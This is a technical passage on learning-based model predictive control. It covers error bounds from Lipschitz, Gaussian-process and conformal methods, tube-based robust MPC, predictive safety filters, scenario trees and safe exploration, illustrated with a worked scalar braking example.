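For a nonlinear system of unknown form, the designer can assume a Lipschitz constant L with respect to the state and action. Ignoring noise, the recorded values y_j at the points z_j then show that the function at any other point z lies between

max over j of (y_j − L|z − z_j|) and min over j of (y_j + L|z − z_j|).

Manzano and colleagues predict the midpoint and use half the gap as the error bound. They allow a slightly more general condition, Hölder continuity, which replaces the distance with a power of the distance.

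Suppose two noise-free experiments show that u = 0 changes the state by 0 and u = −0.1 changes it by −0.1. With L = 1.2, the prediction at u = −0.05 is −0.05 ± 0.01. At full braking, which lies outside the data, it is −0.1 ± 0.24. The true effect there is −0.3, which is far from the midpoint but inside the interval.

L usually has to be estimated from data too. Manzano and colleagues use the smallest value consistent with the data, which in this example is 1. The error bound between the two experiments is then zero, which is correct only if the function is a straight line there. Without noise, this kind of estimate can never exceed the true constant, but it can fall below it and make the error bound too small. One sign of this is an estimate that keeps rising as data arrive from new regions. Manzano and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as valid as the estimated error bound,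 so they list the bound among their assumptions.

### Gaussian-process confidence bounds

For a Gaussian process whose prediction at z has mean μ(z) and standard deviation σ(z), the usual error bound is

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z) for all z at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

"For all z at once" is essential in MPC, because the optimiser searches through the points and may find the one where a pointwise interval fails. Setting β = 2, as for an ordinary 95% interval, does not provide this. A widely used formula due to Abbasi-Yadkori (2013) is

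β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between data points, where the kernel is the function that specifies how similar two inputs are. R measures the size of the noise, and λ is the noise variance used in the fit. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are no more common than under some normal distribution. B is an upper bound on the true function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates.

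For the simplest kernel, k(u, u′) = uu′, this space contains only the functions bu, and the norm is |b|. The assumed bound B is then a maximum actuator strength, which an engineer might well know. With B = 1.5, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and every recorded action of size 0.1, the bound on the model's error at full braking is 0.17 after 100 steps and 0.019 after 10,000. W must also cover the disturbance, so after 10,000 steps it would be |w| ≤ 0.119.

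For the flexible kernels used to learn nonlinear dynamics, B is much harder to interpret. The norm is larger for less smooth functions, but it does not correspond to a slope or force listed on a data sheet. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers cannot at present derive a limit on the norm from their usual prior knowledge, and reports that an invalid limit led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. A 2025 survey, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, calls the problem "largely unsolved".

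Estimating B from data has the same flaw as estimating L. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) points out that, in its noise-free setting, the norm of the fitted function never exceeds that of the true one, so a designer has to multiply the fitted norm by a safety factor. The data don't determine how large that factor should be. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) recommends deliberately overestimating B when it is unknown, though this slows exploration. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) is part of more recent work on estimating the norm from samples.

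A Bayesian bound avoids B by assuming that the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. This assumption can't be verified either, and the survey recommends non-Bayesian bounds where the controller needs robust safety guarantees. With either kind of bound, prediction errors on new data that often exceed β·σ, after allowing for noise, are clear evidence that the bound is too small. Even without such errors, β·σ may be too small in regions without data, where it can't be checked.

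Recent work has done more to improve the bounds than to justify B. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several bounds in a simulated safe-control task with δ = 0.001 and up to 1,000 learning steps. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound gives the lowest success rate. To reduce computing time, *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the full Gaussian process with a fixed number of features. It retains a uniform bound for sub-Gaussian noise and a bounded range of states and actions.

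### Neural ensembles and conformal prediction

Neural networks have no comparable formula. A common substitute is to train an ensemble of networks from different random initial weights and use the disagreement between their predictions to measure uncertainty. However, networks with the same architecture and training data can all make the same wrong prediction, so this measure needs to be calibrated against errors on held-out data.

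Conformal prediction bounds the model's error without assumptions about the network. Each of n held-out cases gets a score, for example the prediction error divided by the ensemble's disagreement. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If a new case is exchangeable with the held-out cases, its score is no larger than the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. For n = 999 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. For the same n and α = 0.001, it is the largest score, which is the case m = 1 of the calculation above.

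The steps of a single run are rarely exchangeable, since each state depends on the previous one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each run by its largest model error. Runs from independently drawn starting states are exchangeable as long as the same policy controls them all. The resulting guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and a designer may want more assurance about the set actually collected. By the paper's formula, 95% coverage with 99% confidence in the calibration data requires using the 998th smallest of 1,000 scores as the error bound, instead of the 951st.

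### Why a new policy invalidates the calibration

The policy determines which states and actions occur, and so which errors occur. In the running example, where the true b is 0.8 and the model uses b = 1, a cautious policy with actions up to 0.05 never produces an error above 0.11, whereas a policy that brakes fully can produce an error of 0.16. Errors from the two policies are not exchangeable, and the larger errors would not appear in any number of cautious runs. Using the bound also changes the policy, because a controller with a new margin takes different actions.

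Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a case in which this causes failure. The state x must stay above zero, and the model has the sign of the actuator wrong. The calibration policy pushes gently in what happens to be the safe direction, so every calibration run stays within the limit. A safety filter, which changes a default action only as much as its safety condition requires, then uses the calibrated margin. Because the sign is wrong, a larger margin makes the filter push harder towards the limit. In their numerical example, the margin is about 1.34, but the actual error is at least 2.5 at the start of every run with the filter. All of these runs violate the constraint, although the calibration was meant to give 90% coverage. The filter is not MPC, but MPC with a calibrated error set has the same circular dependence.

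They fix this by adding an allowance for the change of policy. The new margin must be at least the old threshold plus the largest possible rise in the score when the policy changes. They compute this rise from Lipschitz constants of the true system, the model and the policy, so they again rely on an assumption about steepness. The allowance also grows exponentially with the length of a run, which favours small policy changes and short runs.

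Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, give more weight to calibration points near the planned state and action. A point at distance d gets weight ρ^d, with ρ at most 1. The coverage is then at least 1 − α minus a gap that depends on how much the error distribution differs between the calibration points and the planned one. To limit the gap, they assume that the distribution changes gradually with distance, at a rate the user has to know. At their failure level of α = 0.1/15 per step, the bound is finite only if the weights of the calibration points add up to at least 149. Far from the data, this may require ρ to be close to 1, which gives distant and possibly irrelevant points almost full weight.

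They tested this on simulated vehicles with neural-network models and used a second network to predict the shape of the error set at each state and action. For a car within its training region, the errors stayed inside the set in over 99.33% of steps, which was the target. Outside that region, the first errors fell outside the set, and coverage recovered only as the controller added new measurements. A guarantee matters most there, but the new measurements may violate the proof's independence assumption.

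In a harder task, where the car had to cross a region without training data, MPC without an error set failed in 2 of 10 runs. It failed once with a calibrated set of fixed shape and never with the state-dependent set. For a quadcopter with 12 states, MPC with the state-dependent set succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 without an error set, and one of the two failures was numerical and caused no collision. Ten runs per method are too few to establish a failure probability of a few per cent, but the quadcopter result suggests that even an imperfect error set is much better than none. The same paper cites a 2025 method by Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager that calibrates neural ensembles and switches to a safe fallback policy in unfamiliar conditions, so it does not rely on the bound there.

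Adaptive conformal prediction does not assume exchangeability. It adjusts the threshold during operation, widening the set when too many errors fall outside it. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) adopts it because exchangeability easily fails for dynamical time series. Dropping the assumption weakens the guarantee. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) extends the method to errors over several future steps, but its safety guarantee is asymptotic and long-run. Failures can still cluster early on as long as they become rare enough later, so the guarantee is of little use for a system that cannot survive its first violation.

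## Building the error bound into the controller

The most common way to plan with an error set W is tube-based MPC, a form of robust MPC. Zanon and Gros use it with a linear model, x+ = Ax + Bu + w, and treat everything nonlinear in the real system as part of w. For now, we assume that b = 1 exactly in the running example, so W is the interval |w| ≤ 0.1.

### The tube

The controller starts from a nominal plan, which assumes w = 0. The plan's actions are v_0, v_1, … and its states are z_0, z_1, …, beginning at the measured state. Errors will push the actual state x_k away from z_k, but the controller will also be able to react. The tube accounts for this with a simple correction rule,

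u_k = v_k − K(x_k − z_k),

where the gain K determines how strongly the action responds to a deviation. Subtracting the nominal dynamics from the actual ones shows that the deviation e_k = x_k − z_k follows e_(k+1) = (A − BK)e_k + w_k. The set E(k) of all possible deviations is therefore given by

E(k+1) = (A − BK)E(k) + W, with E(0) = {0}.

The sum of two sets contains every sum of one element from each. The tube consists of the sets z_k + E(k), which contain the actual path for every error in W.

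With K = 0.7, the deviation in the running example halves at each step (1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5) before a new error of up to 0.1 is added. Without feedback, it would grow by 20%.

| Step | Largest deviation, K = 0.7 | Action needed for correction | Largest deviation, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.105 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.123 | 0.364 |
| 6 | 0.197 | 0.138 | 0.993 |
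| 7 | 0.198 | 0.139 | 1.192 |
| Limit | 0.200 | 0.140 | none |

At the seventh step, the tube without feedback is wider than the permitted interval |x| ≤ 1, so no plan of seven or more steps can satisfy the constraints. The disturbances are the same with or without feedback, but planning without feedback is far too pessimistic because it leaves out all future measurements.

The controller measures the state and makes a new plan at every step, so it doesn't apply the correction rule to the system. The rule is needed only to prove that a safe reaction exists. A more accurate tube would follow what the re-optimising controller would do from each possible state, but Zanon and Gros point out that this takes a lot of computation.

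### Tightened constraints and the terminal set

The nominal plan must leave room for the tube. In the example, this means |z_k| ≤ 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825 at steps 1, 2 and 3, with the bound tightening toward 0.8 at later steps. The planned actions also need a margin, because corrections use part of the actuator's range. The first action may use the full 0.3, but the next two are limited to 0.23 and 0.195, and the limit approaches 0.16 for later actions.

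For a system with several states, the margin for each limit is the most that the deviation and its correction can move the state and action towards that limit. If W is a polytope (a set with flat sides), a small linear program gives each margin. Zanon and Gros show that these programs split into independent problems, one per past error, that can be solved in parallel. The margins depend on W and K but not on the measured state, so the controller can calculate them in advance.

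The terminal set must now be robustly invariant. The terminal control law has to give a permitted action at every state in the set and keep the next state in the set for every error in W. With the law κ(x) = −0.7x, the set |x| ≤ 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.429 qualifies, because the next state is at most 0.314 from the target even under the worst error. The plan's last state also needs a margin for the tube, so a two-step plan has to end within 0.429 − 0.15 = 0.279 of the target.

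### Repairing the feasibility proof

The tube version of the proof allows the system to arrive at z_1 + w, for any w in W, while the exact-model proof required it to arrive exactly at the predicted state z_1.

1. The new candidate plan keeps the old actions v_1, …, v_(N−1) and adds the correction for w. Its k-th state is z_(k+1) + (A − BK)^k·w.
2. The old plan kept z_(k+1) away from the limits by the margin for step k + 1. This state is now only k steps ahead and needs the smaller margin for step k.
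3. The difference between the two margins is exactly the largest shift that (A − BK)^k·w can cause, so the candidate respects the limits. The same holds for the actions.
4. The terminal law supplies the last action, and robust invariance keeps the end of the candidate in the tightened terminal set.

Suppose the state is 0.6 and N = 2. The optimal plan for the stage cost x² + u² applies −0.3 and −0.23, with predicted states 0.42 and 0.274. The worst disturbance takes the system to 0.52 instead of 0.42. The candidate's first action is then −0.23 − 0.7 × 0.1 = −0.3, which is still permitted because the plan's second action left 0.07 in reserve. This action gives a predicted state of 0.324, and the terminal law then brings the state to 0.162, well within the required bound of 0.279.

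Zanon and Gros state that if the first optimization problem has a solution and W contains every difference between prediction and reality, then every later problem also has a solution and the real system satisfies the constraints at all times. The proof assumes that W, K and the model stay fixed, so changing them during operation requires further precautions.

The guarantee reduces the range of states that a short-horizon controller accepts. With N = 2, the exact-model controller accepted states up to 0.806, whereas the robust one accepts |x| ≤ 0.603. In general, the robust controller accepts |x| ≤ 1 − 0.571/1.2^N, which gives a bound of 0.72 for N = 4 and 0.91 for N = 10. This range approaches the safe set |x| ≤ 1 as the horizon grows.

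### Stability around the target

No controller can hold the running example at exactly zero, because the next disturbance can move the state by up to 0.1 whatever action the controller picks. Input-to-state stability is still provable, by the same inequality as for controllers that ignore model errors. For those controllers, a hard state constraint could invalidate the inequality by leaving the next optimization problem without a solution. The tightened constraints prevent this for every error in W, because the candidate plan always exists and has finite cost.

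The inequality guarantees a decrease in V_N only where the stage cost exceeds the effect of the error, so the state approaches a set around the target. With the terminal cost for the control law u = −0.7x, about 1.99x², the two-step controller applies roughly u = −0.79x near the target, and the state ends up within 0.17 of zero.

### One robust controller or two models

The simplest design uses the same model's predictions for both the cost and the constraints. A more accurate model with a smaller W then directly enlarges the operating range. But every change to the model also changes W, the margins and the terminal set, so any update meant to improve performance can invalidate the safety proof.

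Learning-based MPC uses a fixed, simple model with a generous error set to handle the constraints, and a learned model to predict the cost of the same actions. *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based MPC with Partially-Unknown Cost Function* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2021) analyses a version in which the true system is Ax + Bu plus a nonlinear correction, which has unknown parameters but is assumed always to lie in a known set W. One of the paper's motivating cases is heating and air conditioning, where the controller has to learn how each occupant weighs comfort against energy use.

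Dogan and colleagues prove safety using a set Ω that is robustly invariant for the fixed model. The optimiser may only choose a first action whose predicted next state lies in Ω with a margin for W. The actual next state then lies in Ω, and from there the fixed linear law gives a permitted plan for the next problem. The proof does not use the learned parameters. They stress that the estimates at successive steps need not be related, so a designer can replace the learning algorithm without redoing the proof.

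In the running example, a fixed model with b = 1 and |w| ≤ 0.16 covers every true b between 0.8 and 1.2. The learned estimate could then have the wrong sign without causing the system to violate its limits. It could still cause poor control, including an oscillation inside the limits like the one with b̂ = 0.5, because the proof covers safety but not stability. Collecting more data also doesn't make the controller less cautious, because its error set is fixed.

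Requiring the first predicted state to lie in Ω keeps the proof simple but limits which states the controller accepts. With b = 1, |w| ≤ 0.1 and K = 0.7, it accepts only |x| ≤ 0.52. Dogan and colleagues note that the full version of learning-based MPC uses a tube and applies the condition at the end of the plan. With a ten-step plan, that version accepts |x| ≤ 0.91.

### Predictive safety filters

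A designer may already have a controller that performs well but has no guarantee, such as a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A predictive safety filter leaves this controller in place and uses MPC only to check its actions. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, describe the procedure:

1. The other controller proposes an action u_L.
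2. The filter searches for a plan that respects the tightened constraints, ends in a terminal set and starts with an action as close as possible to u_L.
3. If a plan can start with u_L itself, the filter applies u_L. Otherwise it applies the closest action it found.

The shifted plan guarantees that the filter can always find an action. Wabersich and colleagues argue that a short horizon is often enough for safety even when good performance needs a long one. For example, checking that a car can still brake to a low speed requires predicting a few seconds ahead, while planning a comfortable drive that anticipates the road requires predicting much further.

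A badly trained controller might propose u = 0.3 at every step, which pushes the state outwards. With K = 0.7, the filter keeps nominal states within 0.8 and nominal actions within 0.16. The terminal law −0.2z keeps any nominal state constant, so the whole interval |z| ≤ 0.8 can serve as the terminal set and one step of planning is enough. If the nominal state starts at 0.5, the filter permits nominal actions of 0.16, then −0.112, and then −0.16 at every step after that. The nominal state rises to 0.76 and then to 0.8, where it stays. The actual state stays within 0.2 of the nominal state, so it never exceeds 1.

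The result is safe but useless if the task was to reach zero. A filter like this guarantees constraint satisfaction, but stability depends on the controller it supervises. Its main advantage is that this controller can be anything, including a human operator or a policy trained on rewards that can only be measured, which MPC could not optimise directly.

Wabersich and colleagues also note that replacing some of the learning algorithm's actions adds nonlinearity to the system it interacts with and can slow convergence. They suggest penalizing the difference between the proposed and applied actions, so that the algorithm learns to avoid interventions. Even then, the filtered controller may perform worse than an unfiltered one that can take unsafe actions.

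### Scenario trees

A scenario tree lets the optimiser plan a separate reaction to each possible outcome, whereas a tube represents all future corrections by one fixed gain. Each node branches into several versions of the model or the disturbance, and every branch must satisfy the constraints. All branches leaving a node must share the same action, because the controller chooses it before the outcome can be observed.

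For a linear system whose error set is a polytope, the tree only needs to branch on the corners of that set, since a convex set that contains the results at the corners also contains everything between them. In the running example, the corners are w = −0.1 and w = 0.1. With two steps and the terminal set |x| ≤ 0.429, the tree has a solution for |x| ≤ 0.603, the same range as the tube. The tree is more useful when there are several states and no single gain suits all the limits, or when the uncertainty lies in the model's parameters and is hard to describe as an added error.

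In *A Learning- and Scenario-based MPC Design for Nonlinear Systems in LPV Framework*, Bao, Abbas and Mohammadpour Velni (2023) build a scenario tree from a learned model. The model is linear at each moment, but its matrix A depends on measured quantities that change over time. A Bayesian neural network, which has probability distributions in place of fixed weights, predicts A and its uncertainty. They sample many possible matrices, cluster them and use the centre of each cluster as a scenario. Because the centres leave out extreme cases, they add two worst-case scenarios from the edges of the predicted range.

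Bao and colleagues first test their controller on a simulated system with two states, where three cluster centres and two worst cases give five scenarios. A full tree over the ten-step horizon would have 5^10 branches, or almost ten million. They therefore branch only at the first step and keep the selected matrix for the rest of the plan, which leaves five branches. The controller steered the system to its target even from the corners of the permitted region, and the terminal cost and terminal set made it converge faster.

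The safety claim is less solid than this result suggests. The theorem requires the sampled models to contain the true system's behaviour with high probability, which Bao and colleagues propose to check on test data. The example uses 500 samples, a fifth of them for testing, and no validation sample lay outside two standard deviations. Even 100 independent samples without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of almost 3%. The identification experiment also used actions on a scale of 0.01, while the controller may use actions up to 1. This difference did little harm in the simulated system, which responds linearly to the action, but it could matter a great deal in other systems.

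Branching only once creates another weakness, because the true matrix can change at every step, but after the first step the plan in each branch covers only one constant matrix. The shifted-plan argument needs a continuation for every possible change, and the shortened tree doesn't contain these continuations. Branching for more steps would add them, but the amount of computation would grow exponentially with the number of branching steps.

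### A design without a terminal set

For a nonlinear system known only through data, a robustly invariant terminal set is hard to compute. Manzano and colleagues leave it out of the optimisation problem. They multiply the terminal cost V_f by a weight λ ≥ 1 and give a guarantee only for starting states with

V_N(x) ≤ Nφ + λγ.

γ defines a region Ω around the target in which V_f is at most γ. According to the model, a local control law works in this region. The stage cost exceeds φ everywhere outside Ω.

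Under this condition, the optimal plan must end in Ω. If it ended outside, its terminal cost would exceed λγ. If the plan had entered Ω at an earlier step, the local law could have completed it for at most λγ, so the plan would not have been optimal. It must therefore have stayed outside Ω throughout, at a cost of more than φ for each of the N steps. The total cost would then exceed Nφ + λγ, which contradicts the condition.

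The rest of the proof resembles the tube version. Tightened constraints keep the shifted plan feasible, and V_N falls by the stage cost minus an allowance for the prediction error. A larger λ enlarges the region where the guarantee holds, but it also increases the allowance, because λ multiplies the effect of errors at the end of the plan. If the error temporarily exceeds its assumed bound, the stability inequality still holds as long as the state remains in this region, but the constraints are no longer guaranteed to hold.

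The simpler design needs wider margins because they don't account for feedback. In the reactor study, the margins after four steps leave a permitted range of 0.60 to 0.73 mol/l, which barely includes the target of 0.62 mol/l. A fifth step would raise the margin at each end from 0.22 to about 0.34 mol/l and leave no permitted range. A task that needs a longer horizon would therefore require a more accurate model or a tube with feedback.

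Learning a better terminal cost is another way to make a short horizon workable. In *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control*, Mittal, Gallieri and colleagues (2020) train a neural network as a Lyapunov function and use it as the terminal cost. The controller can then plan just one step ahead, which gives model errors little time to accumulate. Their stability theorem assumes formal verification that the network's value falls along the closed-loop trajectories. They acknowledge that current verification methods handle only systems with few states, so during training they rely on validation data and counterexamples instead.

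### The objection that robust control is too cautious

The worst case of a tube is often extremely unlikely. If the disturbances in the running example are independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the chance that ten in a row all exceed 0.08 is one in ten billion. A robust controller still reserves part of its input range for such sequences. Model error increases this reserve. If the true b may be as low as 0.8, W has to grow to |w| ≤ 0.16. The largest deviation with K = 0.7 then tends to 0.32, and distant steps of the plan can use only 0.076 of the available 0.3.

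Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the safe set for b = 0.8 is only |x| ≤ 0.7. The rest depends on how the designer describes errors and future corrections.

**State-dependent error sets.** A wrong b causes an error proportional to the action, so |w| ≤ 0.1 + 0.2|u| describes the error more accurately than |w| ≤ 0.16 everywhere. With this bound, the largest deviation from a plan that rests at the target is 0.10 instead of 0.16 after one step, and it tends to 0.28 instead of 0.32. Srinivasan and co-authors apply the same idea in vehicle controllers, using neural networks to adjust the error set to the planned state and action. However, the tube now depends on the plan, so the controller can no longer calculate all margins in advance.

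**Better feedback.** The gain K affects the margins and the terminal set in opposite ways. For |w| ≤ 0.1 and b = 1, the options include the following:

| Gain K | Limit of the state margin | Limit of the action margin | Robust terminal set | Range with N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

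A strong correction keeps the tube narrow but reaches the action limit sooner, which makes the terminal set smaller. With the weakest gain, the controller accepts every safe state using a plan of only two steps, but in a long plan the margins would eventually leave no room within the constraints. Zanon and Gros use the same gain for the tube and the terminal law so that they can reuse the margins when computing the terminal set. Wabersich and colleagues allow separate gains, which eases the conflict between a narrow tube and a large terminal set. Homothetic tubes, used in the 2026 method mentioned in the previous section, give more flexibility by letting the optimiser scale the tube at each step.

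**Probabilistic constraints.** The designer can also accept a small, stated probability of violation. This is the only option for normally distributed disturbances, which have no upper bound. If the disturbance in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.05 and K = 0.7, the deviation has a standard deviation of at most 0.058. A margin of 0.15 then contains the deviation with 99% probability at any given step.

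Under unbounded noise, a single large disturbance can leave standard robust MPC with no solution to its next optimization problem. Wabersich and colleagues avoid this by starting each new plan from the nominal state that the last plan predicted, not from the measured state. Noise can't affect the nominal state, so the problem is always solvable. The measured state still influences the action through the correction rule and the filter's objective.

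The 99% applies to each step separately. Over 1,000 steps, it allows ten violations on average, which may be fine for room temperature but not for collisions. Model error also shouldn't be treated as independent noise, because if b is too high in the model, full braking produces an error of the same sign every time, and the errors don't average out. Wabersich and colleagues therefore bound the model error with a fixed set that must contain it at all steps with a stated probability, and treat only the noise statistically.

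### Computing time

Tube-based MPC adds little computation while the system is running, because the planner solves a problem of the same form with tighter constraints. Most of the extra work is in computing those constraints beforehand. In a partly optimised implementation by Zanon and Gros, recomputing them took about twice as long as solving one MPC problem. The controller needs to recompute them only when W, K or the model changes, and it can do so less often than it acts. A complicated error set slows this computation and adds terminal constraints.

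Nonlinear models require more computation. Zanon and Gros describe the computation for nonlinear robust MPC as typically prohibitive, although this depends on how fast the system is. Manzano and colleagues needed less than a second per step on a laptop processor for a reactor that requires a new action only every 30 seconds, but a drone would leave far less time to compute each action.

Scenario trees require a lot of computation even before the controller starts. To compute the terminal set and terminal cost, Bao and colleagues use every combination of the extreme values of the entries of A. This gives 2^4 = 16 matrices for two states and 2^16 = 65,536 for four. A designer with a fast system and more than a few states will usually have to use a tube with a simple error set and accept some loss of range.

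### Softened constraints

An error outside W can still take the system to a state where the robust problem has no solution. Many designers soften the constraints so that the solver still returns an action. They give each state constraint a slack variable σ_k ≥ 0, which measures how far the plan exceeds the tightened limit, and add a penalty ρσ_k to the objective. Zanon and Gros soften the state and terminal constraints but not limits that involve only the action, because the controller can always respect those.

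The penalty is exact if ρ is large enough that the plan respects the limits whenever possible. For example, a one-step controller at x = 0.9 that minimises u² and must keep the predicted next state within 0.9 has to apply u = −0.18. Braking slightly less would reduce u² by 0.36 per unit change in u, so any ρ above 0.36 makes the penalty for a violation larger than the reduction. At x = 1, where full braking is necessary, the threshold is 0.6.

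A purely quadratic penalty doesn't have this property, because it is almost zero for small violations. With a penalty of 100σ², the same controller would exceed the tightened limit by 0.0018 even though it could have stayed within that limit. Mittal and colleagues combine a quadratic penalty with a heavily weighted absolute value, which supplies the slope at zero that an exact penalty needs.

Softening the constraints makes the problem solvable again but does not guarantee safety. Suppose an unmodelled gust takes the state to 1.05. The hard-constrained problem has no solution, while the softened one with a large ρ gives full braking, which is the best available action. With no further disturbance, the next state is 0.96, back within the limits. Under the worst disturbance in W, the next state is 1.06 and the excess keeps growing by 20% per step, although the solver reports success in both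 cases.

Zanon and Gros make the same distinction. They expect the system to recover safety quickly once W includes the new error, but accept that safety may be lost in the meantime. An engineer who uses softened constraints should therefore record the slack variables, because a nonzero σ_k means the proof no longer covers the current state, even if the system has not crossed any real limit.

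## Exploring without violating constraints

Shrinking a robust controller's error set takes informative data, which routine operation may never produce. Suppose that both coefficients of the running example are unknown, so x+ = ax + bu + w, and that the controller always applies u = −0.7x. The data then determine only that a − 0.7b is about 0.5. This fits both the true values, a = 1.2 and b = 1, for which the safe set is |x| ≤ 1, and a = 1.34 and b = 1.2, for which it is only |x| ≤ 0.76. More data of the same kind can't separate the two, so the controller has to deviate from its usual action without leaving the safe set.

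### Safe actions and random noise

An action is safe at x if it keeps the next state in the safe set for every error in W. With b = 1 and a positive x, this means 1.2x + u + 0.1 ≤ 1, so u can be at most 0.9 − 1.2x. Up to x = 0.5, every permitted action is safe. Above that, the range of safe actions narrows steadily as x increases. A tube-based controller (here with K = 0.7) narrows the range further because its plan must end in a terminal set.

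| State | Safe actions | Allowed by a ten-step tube | Allowed by a two-step tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.30 to 0.30 | −0.30 to 0.19 | −0.30 to −0.18 |
| 0.7 | −0.30 to 0.06 | −0.30 to −0.05 | none |
| 0.9 | −0.30 to −0.18 | −0.30 to −0.29 | none |
| 1.0 | −0.30 only | none | none |

Reinforcement learning algorithms with continuous actions usually explore by adding random noise to the policy's action. Suppose the controller would apply −0.25 at x = 0.9, and the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The resulting action is unsafe 15% of the time because it is above −0.18. (Another 25% of the time it is below −0.3, but the actuator's limit raises it to −0.3, which is safe.) An unsafe action leads to a violation only if the disturbance also pushes outwards. If the disturbance is uniform too, the state breaks its limit in about 1.1% of steps from x = 0.9, giving a 68% chance of at least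 one violation in 100 such steps. At x = 1, safe exploration is impossible.

For this reason, Gros calls adding arbitrary noise to the policy "a poor idea". A designer could clip the noisy action to the safe range in the scalar example, where that range is simple. With several states and a long plan, the MPC constraints define the safe actions only implicitly, so it is easier to let the optimiser enforce the constraints.

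### Perturbing the cost instead of the action

*Reinforcement Learning based on MPC and the Stochastic Policy Gradient Method* (Gros and Zanon, 2021) explores by randomising the MPC objective. At each step, the controller draws a random vector q, adds qᵀu_0 to the cost and solves the MPC problem with the same model and constraints. The solution is optimal for a slightly perturbed objective, but it still satisfies every constraint. If the MPC is robust and its error set is valid, the first action is safe. The controller still solves only one problem per step.

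Suppose the objective at x = 0.9 is (u + 0.25)², so the controller normally applies −0.25. Adding a term qu to this objective moves its minimum to −0.25 − q/2. If q is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, the minimum has the same spread as the noisy action above, but the optimiser stops at the edges of the safe range, returning exactly −0.18 for 15% of the draws and exactly −0.3 for 25%.

Recursive feasibility still holds under the perturbation because its proof doesn't use the objective, but stability gets weaker. In the running example, two permitted first actions differ by at most 0.6, so the perturbed plan's value under the original objective is at most 0.6|q| higher than the shifted plan's. This adds 0.6|q| to the right-hand side of the stability inequality, much as another bounded disturbance would, and the state settles in a larger region around the target.

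Another option is to add a penalty on the distance between u_0 and a randomly chosen action. With a heavy penalty, the controller applies the safe action closest to the random one. At x = 0.9, with random actions spread evenly over the actuator's range, the applied action is −0.18 in 80% of cases. Gros also allows random changes to other parameters of the cost, as long as the model and constraints stay fixed.

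The simulation by Gros and Zanon does not test safety, because it penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them and has unbounded disturbances.

### One-sided exploration and biased gradients

Exploration becomes one-sided when the unperturbed plan already touches a constraint. For example, a controller that minimises u² applies u = −0.18 at x = 0.9, which is at the edge of the safe range. Adding qu to the cost changes this action only if q exceeds 0.36, the rate at which u² falls as the controller brakes less. If q is drawn uniformly between −0.6 and 0.6, 80% of the draws leave the action unchanged, and the rest make the controller brake harder.

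This can mislead policy gradient methods, which change θ in the direction that lowers the expected cost. Some of them estimate that direction from the advantage A, the extra long-run cost of deviating by e from the policy's action at one step. They fit a straight line through the origin to A as a function of e. Suppose the true relationship is

A = 0.05e + e².

The slope at e = 0 is 0.05, so braking slightly harder (a small negative e) would lower the cost. If the deviations are symmetric around zero, the quadratic term cancels out and the fitted slope is also 0.05. If they lie evenly between −0.12 and 0, the fitted slope is −0.04, which wrongly implies that harder braking raises the cost, and the algorithm would change the policy in the wrong direction. Smaller deviations reduce the bias, and with a range of −0.03 to 0 the fitted slope has the right sign again. Gros says that the bias seems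 small in practice and that few reinforcement learning methods seem to use this kind of linear fit, but gives no measurements.

The stochastic policy gradient method depends on how the probability density of each action changes with θ, but there is no ordinary density at −0.18 if 80% of the draws give exactly that action. Gros and Zanon replace the hard limit with a barrier, a penalty that rises to infinity as the action approaches the limit. Each value of q then leads to a different action, so the algorithm can compute the density. With a barrier weight of 0.001, the controller in the example applies −0.1827 for q = 0 and −0.1836 for q = 0.1. The smoothed action still satisfies the constraints, and the extra computation is typically a fraction of that needed to solve the MPC problem.

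### Growing a certified region

Random perturbations waste many steps on actions whose effects the model already predicts well. With a Gaussian process model, the controller can instead steer the system to where predictions are most uncertain, provided that the trajectory is provably safe.

An influential early method, from *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), uses a Lyapunov function to explore safely. It defines safety as staying in the region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy brings the system to its target. The method is for systems without disturbances. It starts with a Lyapunov function v and a policy that works in a small region around the target, then repeats three steps.

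1. For each state on a grid, use the Gaussian process's confidence bound to find the actions that lower v even in the worst case.
2. Choose the policy that passes this test on the largest possible region of the form v(x) ≤ c.
3. Take a measurement at an uncertain state and action from which the system stays in that region, and update the model.

In the running example without disturbance, with v(x) = |x|, full braking moves a distant state inwards if |x| < 1.5b. If the data raise the proven lower bound on b from 0.4 to 0.6, the certified region grows from |x| < 0.6 to |x| < 0.9. The system does not have to visit the new states for them to be certified, because the model generalises from data collected nearer the target.

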